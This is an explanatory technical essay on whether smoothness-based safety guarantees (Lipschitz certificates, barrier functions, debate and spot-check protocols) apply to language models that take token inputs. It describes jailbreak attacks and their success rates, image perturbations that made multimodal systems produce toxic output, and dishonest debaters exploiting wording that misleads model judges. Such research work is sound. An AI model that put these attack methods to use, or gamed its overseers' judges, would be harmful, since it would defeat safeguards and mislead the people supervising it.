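# Do Safety Guarantees That Assume Smoothness Hold for Language Models with Token Inputs?

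## What does smoothness mean when the input is text?

A safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that an AI system will behave in a stated way across a whole set of conditions, including ones nobody has tried. Many of these proofs assume smoothness, meaning that a small change in some quantity, such as the input, produces only a small change in what the system does. This assumption is natural for a system whose inputs are pixel brightnesses or joint angles, which can change by very small amounts. A language model takes in text, and the smallest possible change to a text is to replace, add or delete one symbol. A change of that size can sometimes turn a model's refusal into compliance. One therefore has to decide what counts as a small change to text before asking whether a guarantee holds for language models.

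### From text to probabilities

A language model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number. Tokens come from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary, and can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025), "Hello", "world" and "!" become 7592, 2088 and 999. The numbers are only labels. Token 2088 isn't necessarily closer in meaning to token 2089 than to any other token, so the difference between two labels is useless as a measure of change.

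The model then replaces each label with that token's embedding, a vector of real numbers learned in training. A stack of transformer layers processes the sequence of vectors, and the vector at the last position yields one score for every token in the vocabulary (*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, 2025). The softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) writes this step as p = softmax(We), where e is the final vector and W is a learned matrix. The model draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again. The computation between the embedding lookup and the draw uses real numbers, for which distance and slope have their ordinary meaning, but the user's prompt and the model's reply are both strings of tokens.

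Developers train chat models to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Jailbreaks are inputs that defeat this training, which Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe as adversarial texts that get past a model's safeguards and lead it to generate harmful content. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that once a model began its answer with harmful output, it continued producing it without further intervention from the attacker.

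A model's behaviour on a given prompt can be summarised by its refusal score, which is the probability that it refuses. Computing the score requires deciding which replies count as refusals. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers now usually leave judgements about harm to another language model, which makes mistakes of its own. Any mistakes in assigning the score carry over to theorems about it.

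### The Lipschitz constant and the margin certificate

A function is continuous at a point if its output stays as close as one likes to its value there, provided the input stays close enough. Continuity puts no limit on steepness, though, and a guarantee needs one. The Lipschitz condition supplies it. A function f is Lipschitz if there is a number K such that, for every pair of inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K × d(x, y),

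where d is the distance between the inputs. The smallest K that works is the Lipschitz constant. For f(x) = 3x it is 3. The absolute value |x| has constant 1 in spite of its corner at zero, so a function need not be differentiable to qualify. The square root, on the interval from 0 to 1, is continuous but has no finite constant, because it rises ever more steeply near zero.

The definition also applies to inputs that aren't vectors. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known constants, states it for any metric space. A metric space is a set with a distance that is zero only between identical points, is the same in both directions, and is never longer than a route through a third point.

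The main use of K in this field is to prove that a decision is stable. Suppose a classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. Let the margin m be the gap between the winner and its nearest rival at input x, and suppose that each score changes by at most K times the distance. Now move to another input at distance d. The winner's score falls by at most Kd and a rival's rises by at most Kd, so the gap is still at least m − 2Kd. That is positive as long as

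d < m / (2K),

and within that distance no other class can win. This is a certificate: a proof that a stated behaviour holds for every input in a stated set, here a ball around x. The certified radius is the largest distance that the proof covers.

Suppose a model takes inputs with two coordinates, a and b, and scores refusing as 0.6a + 0.8b and complying as 0.8a − 0.6b. At the point (3, 1) the scores are 2.6 and 1.8, so the model refuses with a margin of 0.8. Each score changes by at most 1 per unit of straight-line distance, because the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) both have length 1. With K = 1, the certified radius is 0.4. The worst possible step of that length ends near (3.06, 0.60), where the scores are about 2.32 and 2.08, so the model still refuses.

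The decision actually flips at a distance of about 0.57. The certificate gives a smaller distance because it assumes that one step can produce both the winner's steepest fall and the rival's steepest rise, but in this example those two directions are at right angles. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves a version that can close this gap. If K bounds the change in the whole list of scores at once, with straight-line distance used for both inputs and scores, the 2 in the formula becomes √2. K is again 1 here, so the certified distance is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, which is exactly the distance to the boundary.

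Multiplying both scores by ten raises the margin to 8, but it also raises K to 10, so the radius stays at 0.4. A large margin alone is therefore not evidence of stability. Brau and colleagues show this with a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 on the picture, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture.

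Finding K is the hard part. Most standard layers have a finite constant, though attention, the core of the transformer, has one only if its inputs are bounded. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound on K for the whole network, but the product is usually far too high. Fifty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give about 640 million, and the certified radius shrinks in proportion. Underestimating K is worse, because the certified radius is then too large. Faulty software can also issue false certificates. Brau and colleagues describe a program that certified a model on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, even though attacks within the certified distance succeeded more often than that figure allowed.

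Even a sound certificate guarantees only that a model's output is stable, not that it is correct. If a model wrongly complies with a harmful request, a certificate at that request proves that the model also complies with every nearby one.

### Every function on tokens is Lipschitz

For text, the simplest distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, and Luo and colleagues list it as a proper metric. The margin proof used only the distance between vectors, so it carries over unchanged, with the certified radius now a number of edits. Researchers have already trained text classifiers on this principle. *CluCERT* (2025), a certification method for language models, defines the radius through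 Hamming distance. A radius of d means that the prediction stays the same no matter which d or fewer tokens an attacker changes or how the attacker chooses them.

The Lipschitz condition is too easy to meet when the input is text. A model accepts a limited number of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so its possible inputs form a finite set, and any two different inputs are at least distance 1 apart. Every function on such a set is continuous, because no other input lies closer than 1 to x, so the output cannot change within that distance. Every numerical function on the set is also Lipschitz, because dividing the difference between its highest and lowest outputs by the smallest distance between inputs gives a valid K. Even a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each prompt by coin toss is Lipschitz. The condition excludes far more functions when the inputs are vectors. Brau and colleagues note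 that a classifier's final decision on vectors can never be Lipschitz unless it is constant, because it jumps at the boundary, so their theorem concerns the scores behind the decision.

Under Hamming distance, the refusal score of any model, trained or untrained, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, because the score lies between 0 and 1 and different prompts differ in at least one token. If the model refuses when its score r is above 1/2, the two classes have scores r and 1 − r, and the margin is 2r − 1, which is at most 1. A certificate based on this bound therefore covers only distances below 1/2. The smallest edit has size 1, so the certificate covers only the original prompt.

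Switching to relative Hamming distance does not help. It divides the number of substituted tokens by the prompt length, so one substitution in a 100-token prompt has size 0.01. The bound on K then rises to 100 and the radius falls to 0.005, which is still too small to allow a single substitution.

So a guarantee for a text model is useful only if the model's constant K is small compared with its margin. With r = 0.95 the margin is 0.9, so a certificate for one substitution needs K below 0.45, and a certificate for ten needs K below 0.045. Under Hamming distance, K is the largest change in the refusal score that one substitution can cause in any prompt of a given length, because any larger substitution attack is a chain of single ones. A certificate for ten substitutions therefore requires that changing one token in any prompt of that length always moves the refusal score by less than 4.5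 percentage points.

No useful model can have a small constant everywhere. "How do I make a bomb?" and "How do I make a cake?" may differ in a single token, and a good model refuses the first and answers the second, which puts its constant close to 1. A small bound is compatible with good behaviour only if it is local, covering texts near a particular prompt rather than all texts.

Measuring distance between embeddings restores the ordinary geometry, but it does not by itself give a guarantee about text. A user who types can only produce vectors that are embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary. If the point (3, 1) in the example were one token's embedding and the nearest other token's embedding were at distance 1, the certified radius of 0.4 would be correct, but no other text would fall within it.

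### Counting the neighbours

Where the Lipschitz bound is too weak, one could run the model on every nearby prompt instead. With 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, a prompt has 100 × 99,999 neighbours at Hamming distance 1, or about 10 million. Single-token insertions add roughly 10 million more. At distance 2, there are 4,950 pairs of positions and 99,999² ways to fill each pair, or about 5 × 10¹³ prompts. At a thousand prompts a second, checking all the one-token substitutions takes just under three hours, and checking all the two-token substitutions takes nearly 1,600 years.

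If the model still refused after every possible one-token substitution, that check would be a certificate of radius 1 that doesn't assume smoothness. It would hold only for that prompt, and only if one run is enough to determine the model's refusal score. Checking every variant is infeasible beyond one edit, so a guarantee there needs either an argument that covers many neighbours at once or a weaker kind of claim.

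### Attacks and certificates

An attack searches for an input that makes the model misbehave, and one success shows that the model is unsafe at that input. A certificate shows that the model is safe for every input in a set. If an attack fails, the model may still be unsafe, because the search may have looked in the wrong places. The model may also be safe where an attempt at a certificate fails, because the bound may be too loose. In the two-coordinate example, steps of length 0.5 are safe, but the basic formula does not cover them. *CluCERT* therefore treats the certified radius as a conservative estimate, and cites experiments in which measured robustness was typically no worse than the estimate and often better.

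Carlini and colleagues tested whether a failed attack is good evidence that a model is robust. They tried two automated text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, an open chat model with safety training. With 30 tokens under the attacker's control, neither attack produced toxic output in more than about 8% of attempts. This could mean that the model was robust or that the attacks were weak, so the team built test cases with known solutions to find out which. They put many different strings in front of text fragments from Wikipedia, ran the older model GPT-2 on each combination, and selected continuations that appeared about once in a million tries. For instance, GPT-2 almost always writes "Obama" after "Barack", but putting "The first name [" in front would probably make it close the bracket instead.

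Brute force had already found a solution to every puzzle. ARCA solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. GBDA went from 3.1% to 9.5% with the same increase. Attacks that miss most of the solutions known to exist cannot support a claim that no solution exists, so the low figures for Vicuna were very weak evidence that it was robust.

Part of the difficulty is that text is discrete. An attacker can use calculus to find which way to nudge an embedding, but the nudged vector will usually match no token. Images do not pose this obstacle. Carlini and colleagues made small changes to the images given to three open systems that accept both images and text, and obtained toxic output every time. Discrete input had made the harmful behaviour harder to find but had not removed it. Rando and colleagues report that the original evaluations of several defences for language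 models overestimated their robustness.

The same paper also questions the use of distance itself. An image classifier can change its answer when someone replaces the cat with a dog, but it shouldn't when the picture looks the same, and a small distance is a reasonable stand-in for "looks the same". Rando and colleagues see no such natural limit for jailbreaks, because harmful output is unacceptable whatever the prompt, and an attacker who cannot succeed within two edits of one request can write another from scratch. A certificate of radius 2 around a 100-token prompt would cover about 5 × 10¹³ of the 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of that length.

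## Which safety guarantees assume smoothness, and in what quantity?

The certificates described so far limit how much a model's output can change when its input changes. Other safety proofs assume that other quantities vary smoothly, such as the model's internal state or a human judge's answers. How much discrete tokens weaken a proof depends on which quantity it assumes is smooth.

| Guarantee | What changes slightly | What must then change little |
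|---|---|---|
| Margin certificate | Input vector | Scores of the possible answers |
| Decoding bound | Next-token distribution | Score of the best continuation |
| Control barrier function | Hidden state of the model | Speed and direction of the state's movement |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Probabilities of the judge's answers | Outcome of the whole task |
| Prover-estimator debate | Chance of error in each subclaim | Chance of error in the conclusion |
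| Single-prover proof | Share of the judge's answers that are wrong | Output, which must stay the same |

Predictions that carry over from one stage of training to the next require smoothness over training time, which a later section covers separately.

### Input vectors, next-token distributions and hidden states

The robustness guarantee for a Lipschitz network requires the network's output to vary smoothly with its input vector. In a language model, that vector is made up of the token embeddings. A certified radius around them can be correct and still contain the embeddings of no other text.

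Some work on decoding, the procedure that picks tokens from a model's probabilities, assumes smoothness in the next-token distribution. In *Entropy-informed Decoding*, Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026) propose a search that follows several continuations where the model is uncertain and only one where it is confident. They prove that this makes fewer serious mistakes than a search with a fixed number of branches. The proof assumes that if two candidate tokens lead to similar distributions over the token that follows, then the best continuations from those candidates have similar scores, measured as the log-probability of the text.

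To test the assumption, they made small random changes to the embeddings of 100 prompts from mathematics, coding and science benchmarks. They compared the change in the continuation's score with the change in the next-token distribution, measured by total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tokens. The ratio of these changes was at most about 1.5 in 95% of cases.

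This is weak evidence about what happens when a token changes, because the theorem compares two different tokens and the experiment only made small changes to embeddings. A Lipschitz constant is also a maximum, so the remaining 5% of cases could determine it. The theorem also concerns the probability of the chosen text, which doesn't measure its safety.

Control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a machine inside a safe region, need smoothness in the machine's state. The function h is positive inside the region and zero at its edge, and a controller keeps h from falling too fast, for example by ensuring that dh/dt ≥ −h. If h starts at 1, it is then at least e⁻ᵗ at time t, so the machine never crosses the edge. The theory assumes that the equations of motion are locally Lipschitz, meaning that some finite K holds in a neighbourhood of each state.

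Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, apply this to a transformer by treating its depth as time, so that each token's vector moves continuously from the first layer to the last. A classifier computes a toxicity score from the last token's vector, which determines the next token. The controller steers only the first token's vector, which influences the last one through attention. They prove that this can keep the score below a threshold if the classifier is twice differentiable, its slope is non-zero at and beyond the edge of the safe region, and moving the first vector can push the last one in any direction. They report no experiments.

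Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control*, extend the method so that the state keeps a set distance from the edge. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers an idealised transformer, not a deployed one, because the mathematical model has no separate layers, no rounding of numbers and no sampling of tokens. They also note that at each state, almost every choice of attention weights allows the steering, but the exceptions may differ from state to state, so developers would have to check their own model's weights.

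In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested barrier functions on four open language models. They trained small networks to tell the hidden states of safe responses from those of unsafe ones, then corrected the hidden state at each token if the networks classed it as unsafe. On Ministral-8B, this reduced the success rate of nine standard attacks, which had also supplied the training data, from 51% to under 1%. It reduced the success rate of an attack that optimises against the defence itself from 74% to about 20%, but on Gemma-2-9B that attack still succeeded 53% of the time. The supporting theorem treats the jump from one token's hidden state to the next as a short, smooth movement. Tran and colleagues say the theorem applies to hidden states and gives no worst-case guarantee for the text.

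### A debate in which the judge checks one step

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on work that is too long or difficult for people to check. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judges between them, and training rewards the winner. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses a version in which an honest debater needs only a practical amount of computation and the judge needs far less. One of its examples is a legal contract written by an AI system that is too long for any expert to read in full for every round of training.

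In their model, a set of instructions M takes a problem x and runs for T steps, some of which put a yes-or-no question to human judgement. They represent human judgement by an oracle O, a black box that answers each question z with yes with some fixed probability, because raters may disagree. Debater A claims that the instructions would output yes with probability at least 2/3. Debater B disputes this. At every step they do the following:

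1. A states the probability that the answer at this step is yes, given the earlier answers.
2. A and B each draw a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, which gives a fair random number if at least one of them drew honestly.
3. If the result is no larger than A's stated probability, they record a yes, and otherwise a no.
4. B may stop the debate and challenge A's probability.

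If B never stops the debate, the last recorded answer decides the outcome. If B does stop it, the judge puts that single question to raters many times and compares the share of yes answers with A's number. A wins if the two are close and loses otherwise.

Suppose a researcher wants to know from the published literature whether caffeine helps students learn, and one instruction is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. A leaves out a study and states that a rater would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If B challenges this, the raters look at that study, and nobody has to read the rest of the analysis.

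When A's claim is true, an honest A wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever B does. When the instructions would output yes with probability below 1/3, an honest B limits A's chance of winning to at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap between these two probabilities.

### What K measures and what it costs

A finite number of raters can pin down a probability only approximately, so A can shade every stated probability by a little without getting caught. Over thousands of steps the shading could add up to a false conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude this with a Lipschitz condition. The instructions M are K-Lipschitz at O if, for every other oracle O′,

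max over x of |P[M with O outputs yes] − P[M with O′ outputs yes]| ≤ K × max over z of |P[O(z) = yes] − P[O′(z) = yes]|.

The small distance is between two judges rather than two texts. K depends on the instructions and the judge's probabilities, not on how a language model responds to a changed token.

K can grow in proportion to the length of the task. Suppose the instructions ask 1,000 questions about a contract and approve it only if every answer is yes. Approval is certain if the raters always answer yes, but if they answer yes to each question with probability 0.999, the chance of approval drops to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A change of 0.001 in each probability therefore changes the chance of approval by about 0.63, so K is at least 630. For smaller changes, the ratio of the two changes approaches 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that K is at most on the order of T.

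K is much smaller when the instructions count votes. If they approve the contract when most of 1,001 answers are yes, and each answer is yes with probability 0.9, K is only about 2.3, because the probabilities have to fall by about 0.4 before the outcome changes much. If the raters were evenly split on every question, K would be about 25. Real contracts may be closer to the demanding case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for example, mention misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

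A large K makes challenges expensive. The judge has to measure a probability to within a small fraction of 1/K, and halving the error of an average takes four times as many samples, so the number of answers grows with K². The printed protocol sets d = 150K, rounded up, and has the judge collect

r = 192 d² log 100

answers after a challenge. For K = 1, d is 150 and d² is 22,500. With the natural logarithm, which the proof implies, r comes to about 19.9 million. For K = 10 it is about 2 billion.

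Someone who carried out the instructions once would ask at most T questions, so with these constants debate saves human labour only on tasks of more than about 20 million steps, even at K = 1. The constants are loose, because the proof allows a 2% chance that the judge's measurement is off by too much, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, gives the same 2% with a sixth of the samples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Its constants differ from the printed ones, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version.

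Better constants would not remove the dependence on K². The method is attractive because the number of human answers stays fixed as tasks get longer, provided K stays fixed too. If K grows as fast as the square root of T, the method no longer reduces the number of human answers needed.

### A judge that is wrong about one question

Human answers are expensive, so developers usually train a model to imitate the raters and let it do most of the judging. The Lipschitz condition sets a strict standard for this trained judge because it measures the distance between two judges by their largest disagreement on any question.

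Suppose such a model agrees with the raters to within 0.001 on every question except one wording, where the raters would always answer no and the model always answers yes. The distance between the two judges is then 1, however accurate the model is on the other questions. With K = 1, the inequality limits the difference in outcomes to at most 1, which is true of any two probabilities, so it guarantees nothing. A smaller error also weakens the guarantee. If the instructions would output yes with probability 2/3 under human judgement, a disagreement of 1/6 on one question lowers the guaranteed probability to 1/2 when K is 1.

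The debate theorem still holds if the trained model acts as the judge, but it then supports the outcome that follows from the model's answers, including its mistakes. Connecting that outcome to what human raters would have concluded requires a bound on how far the model's judgments differ from theirs, and the Lipschitz condition no longer gives a useful one.

The outcome can be right even when the bound is empty. If the instructions pick one of 1,000 questions at random and report the answer, a mistake on one question moves the outcome by at most 0.001. Measuring the average disagreement between judges instead of the largest could capture this, and is reasonable when questions arrive at random. In a debate, though, the competing systems write much of the text that the judge sees, and training rewards a dishonest debater for finding wording on which the judge fails. Such wording may not be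 hard to find, since single tokens can mislead some model judges, as a later section describes.

Discreteness matters only at this point. Under the condition, two phrasings of the same question count as unrelated values of z, so a judge's answers may vary sharply between them, provided they stay close to the reference judge's answers on every input. For a model that reads tokens, that means every wording, and testing a sample of wordings cannot establish it. One open problem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues list is how to handle judges that answer some subset of questions incorrectly.

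### Prover-estimator debate

The 2023 protocol also requires A to write out the whole argument step by step, which recursive debate is meant to avoid. In recursive debate, one debater splits a claim into subclaims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can judge what is left. Its weakness is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into hard ones. Suppose a debater claims that the product of two large primes is itself prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and asserts that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly check that the number is not prime, but finding the false subclaim requires finding a factor, which can be far harder.

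*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into q subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then chooses a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They continue with that subclaim for d levels, until human judgement settles the last one. At each level, Alice is rewarded if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she named, and loses if they are inconsistent in the other direction.

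In the primes example, with ten ranges, Bob can give each range a one-in-ten chance of being the false one. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't point to a large error, and Bob wins because neither side can locate the flaw.

### The stability condition

These rules create a risk for an honest Alice. Suppose her claim is true because ten subclaims are all true. A dishonest Bob says that exactly one of the ten is false, and that each is equally likely to be false. His estimates imply that Alice's claim is certainly false, but the probability he gives each subclaim is off by only 0.1. He can do the same at the next level, where the largest error Alice can point to is only 0.01.

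Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability. A way of splitting a claim is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each answer, taken alone, is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. For the argument with ten necessary parts, ρ is 10. ρ is never more than q, because the conclusion can be wrong only if at least one answer is. Stability is useful when ρ is well below q.

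Their example is a drug that two-thirds of the published studies support, say 400 out of 600. If 100 of the favourable studies are flawed, the drug no longer has majority support. Suppose exactly 100 of the 400, chosen at random, are flawed. Each favourable study then has a 1/4 chance of being flawed, but the conclusion is certain to fail, which is four times as likely, so ρ must be at least 4. No other pattern of errors gives a higher ratio, so ρ is exactly 4, even though there are 600 subclaims.

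An earlier preprint used conditional probabilities in the definition (the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others), which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the coauthors found and fixed the error. The July 2026 version uses marginal probabilities (the chance that each subclaim is true on its own).

The drug example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose each of the 400 favourable studies has a 20% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, about 80 studies are flawed, and the chance that 100 or more are flawed is under 1%. Now suppose instead that there is an 80% chance that a random 100 are all flawed, and otherwise none are. Each study still has a 20% chance of being flawed, but the majority disappears 80% of the time. A dishonest Bob can announce estimates of this second kind, and a bound on marginal probabilities applies to them.

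Even a stable argument can require a lot of computation and many debates. Bob has to consider every combination of answers, and the bound on his computation contains the factor q × 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, that factor is about 10 billion. Alice therefore could not give him 600 studies at once and would have to arrange them in a tree of small groups, each of them stable. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal also grows like ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels in the tree. With five levels and ρ = 4, that is on the order of 1,000 debates. If Bob picked subclaims at random from ten at each level, it would be on the order of 100,000.

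### Why completeness needs stability and soundness does not

Completeness means that an honest Alice with a true claim can earn a known minimum reward against any Bob. Soundness means that an honest Bob can stop a dishonest Alice from earning that much on average.

Completeness depends on stability because of the trick with the ten subclaims. If Bob's estimate for a claim is off by e and his subclaim estimates are consistent with it, at least one of them must be off by e/ρ or more. The protocol multiplies the rewards by ρ at each level down, so the smaller error loses Bob just as much reward. An initial lie of size e therefore gains him e/ρᵈ⁺¹ but later loses him at least e/ρᵈ. The loss is larger than the gain whenever ρ is above 1, so his best strategy is to be honest.

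Soundness has a different proof, in which Bob's estimates can be wrong as long as Alice cannot predict their errors. The proof constructs these estimates by starting with equal probabilities for all answers and adjusting them against any test that Alice has the computing power to run and that distinguishes them from the truth. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains. The proof works whether or not the rule that combines subclaims into a conclusion is stable.

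Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. If Alice knows only an unstable argument for a true claim, she loses, but an unstable argument doesn't help her win with a false claim. Mathematical proofs are typically unstable, since one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply computer-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the protocol for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

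Soundness holds on average over a distribution of questions, so Alice may still win with a false claim on some of them. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists. The procedure that constructs him needs the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him some other way. The protocol also treats human judgement at the last level as correct.

Unlike the conditions on embeddings and hidden states, stability is a smoothness condition designed for discrete inputs, in this case subclaims that are each true or false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the smallest possible ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity, an established measure of how easily a function of yes-or-no inputs changes when groups of inputs flip together. Token inputs don't undermine this condition, though they may still make the judge at the last level unreliable.

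### Spot checks with a single prover

Debate works only if the two systems have comparable abilities and one of them argues for the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether a single untrusted system could convince a judge who checks only a few answers. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for all computations that consult an oracle. The obstacle is again instability, because if the output depends on many random answers all being right, the judge has to check every one.

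Chen and colleagues avoid this by restricting the computation. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. This amounts to a certificate in relative Hamming distance over the list of answers instead of the prompt. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the definition also accounts for the different questions that follow a changed answer.

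In Chen and colleagues' fastest protocol for robust computations, the prover first commits to the full list of questions and answers by sending a hash, a short fingerprint that makes later changes detectable. The prover then gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation produces the claimed output from that list. The judge picks random positions in the list and checks those answers against the oracle. If more than 10% of the answers are false, 44 random checks will find at least one with 99% probability, however long the list is. The number of checks grows like 1/ε. This protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power, but Chen and colleagues also give slower protocols that are secure against provers with unlimited computing power.

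Robustness can tolerate a judge that is completely wrong about a few questions, an error that makes the Lipschitz bound uninformative. If a trained judge is wrong about one question in a hundred, a 5%-robust computation still gives the same output as it would with human raters, but this is no longer guaranteed if the wording that misleads the judge appears in more than 5% of the questions. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against independent mistakes, but much less when several copies of one model make the same mistakes.

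The definition is also strict because it applies to every possible input. Any 60 wrong answers would leave the verdict on the 600 drug studies unchanged, but if the same counting procedure were applied to a drug with 301 favourable studies, a single wrong answer could change the verdict. So a procedure that counts votes is robust by this definition only if close votes never occur.

Chen and colleagues have another protocol that requires an oracle whose answers follow a low-degree polynomial, but does not require a robust computation. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small fraction of points, so checking one random point is very likely to expose a false list of answers. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, though computing the extension at a random point generally requires every entry. For human judgement, that would mean collecting the answer to every question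 in advance.

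## Are transformers smooth in their embedding vectors?

Margin certificates and barrier functions both require that a small change in a transformer's embedding vectors cause only a small change in its output. Transformers are built almost entirely from continuous operations, so whether they meet this requirement depends on how steep those operations can get. Most of the difficulty comes from self-attention, which passes information between tokens.

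### Self-attention has no global constant

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector xᵢ by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The output at position i is a weighted average of the values,

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√s) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√s),

where s is the number of entries in a query. A token therefore draws most on the tokens whose keys point the same way as its query. Models that generate text use masked attention, in which each position averages only over itself and earlier positions.

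*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily large. To see why, suppose there are three tokens, x, 10 and −10, and each is a single number that serves as its own query, key and value. At x = 0, all the dot products for the first token are zero, so the weights are equal and its output is 0. At x = 0.1, the weights shift towards 10 and the output rises to about 5.8. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100 instead, the same change in x raises the output from 0 to almost 100.

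The slope at zero is 1/3 plus the variance of the three numbers, which is 67 in the first case and 6,667 in the second. It grows without bound as the other tokens spread further apart. Kim and colleagues also designed L2 attention, which replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key and computes both with the same matrix. For a fixed number of tokens, its Lipschitz constant is finite, however large the vectors are.

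### Bounded inputs and long prompts

Ordinary attention regains a finite constant if its input vectors have limited length. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large that constant can be. If every vector has length at most R and the prompt has n tokens, the constant of one masked attention head is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n).

Here V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. When ‖V‖, ‖A‖ and R all equal 1, the bound is about 25 for 100 tokens and 245 for 10,000, so it grows like the square root of the length. Raising R to 10 increases the bound for 100 tokens to about 1,740.

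Castin and colleagues also built inputs on which the constant grows like √n, so no general bound can grow more slowly. On passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, the local constant grew more slowly, roughly like n^(1/4), in BERT (an older language model) and in an untrained copy of GPT-2. But in trained GPT-2 it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because longer passages also had larger vectors.

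### Normalisation and depth

Transformers already limit the size of attention's inputs through normalisation layers. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The resulting vectors all lie on an ellipsoid whose size depends on the learned scale, so R cannot exceed a fixed value for any prompt.

The normalisation step is steep for small vectors, though, because it stretches them to a standard size. Two tiny vectors that point in opposite directions come out far apart. Implementations usually add a small number under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. If that number is 0.00001, a common choice, the slope can still reach about 316. In a network with 12 layers and two normalisation steps in each, 24 such factors could in principle multiply to about 10⁶⁰.

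The bound on the Lipschitz constant grows with depth, even without normalisation. Each transformer block adds its output to its input (a residual connection). If each block has a constant of 1 before this addition, it can have a constant of 2 after it, so the bound is 4,096 for 12 blocks and about 280 trillion for 48.

### Transformers trained under a bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the Lipschitz constant small. They removed layer normalisation, replaced the residual sum with a weighted average of a block's input and output, and, after every training step, limited how much each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They trained models with 145 million parameters this way on internet text and measured how often the models predicted the next token correctly.

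| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (ordinary model) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with the small bound was little more than half as accurate as the ordinary model, and the model that matched the ordinary model's accuracy has a bound too large to certify anything. With a margin of 10, its bound of 10²⁶⁴ gives a certified radius of 5 × 10⁻²⁶⁴. Neighbouring double-precision numbers near 1 differ by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a computer could not represent a different input that close. The trade-off was smaller on easier text. A model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare with 60% accuracy and had a lower loss than a published baseline,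 though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not be carefully tuned.

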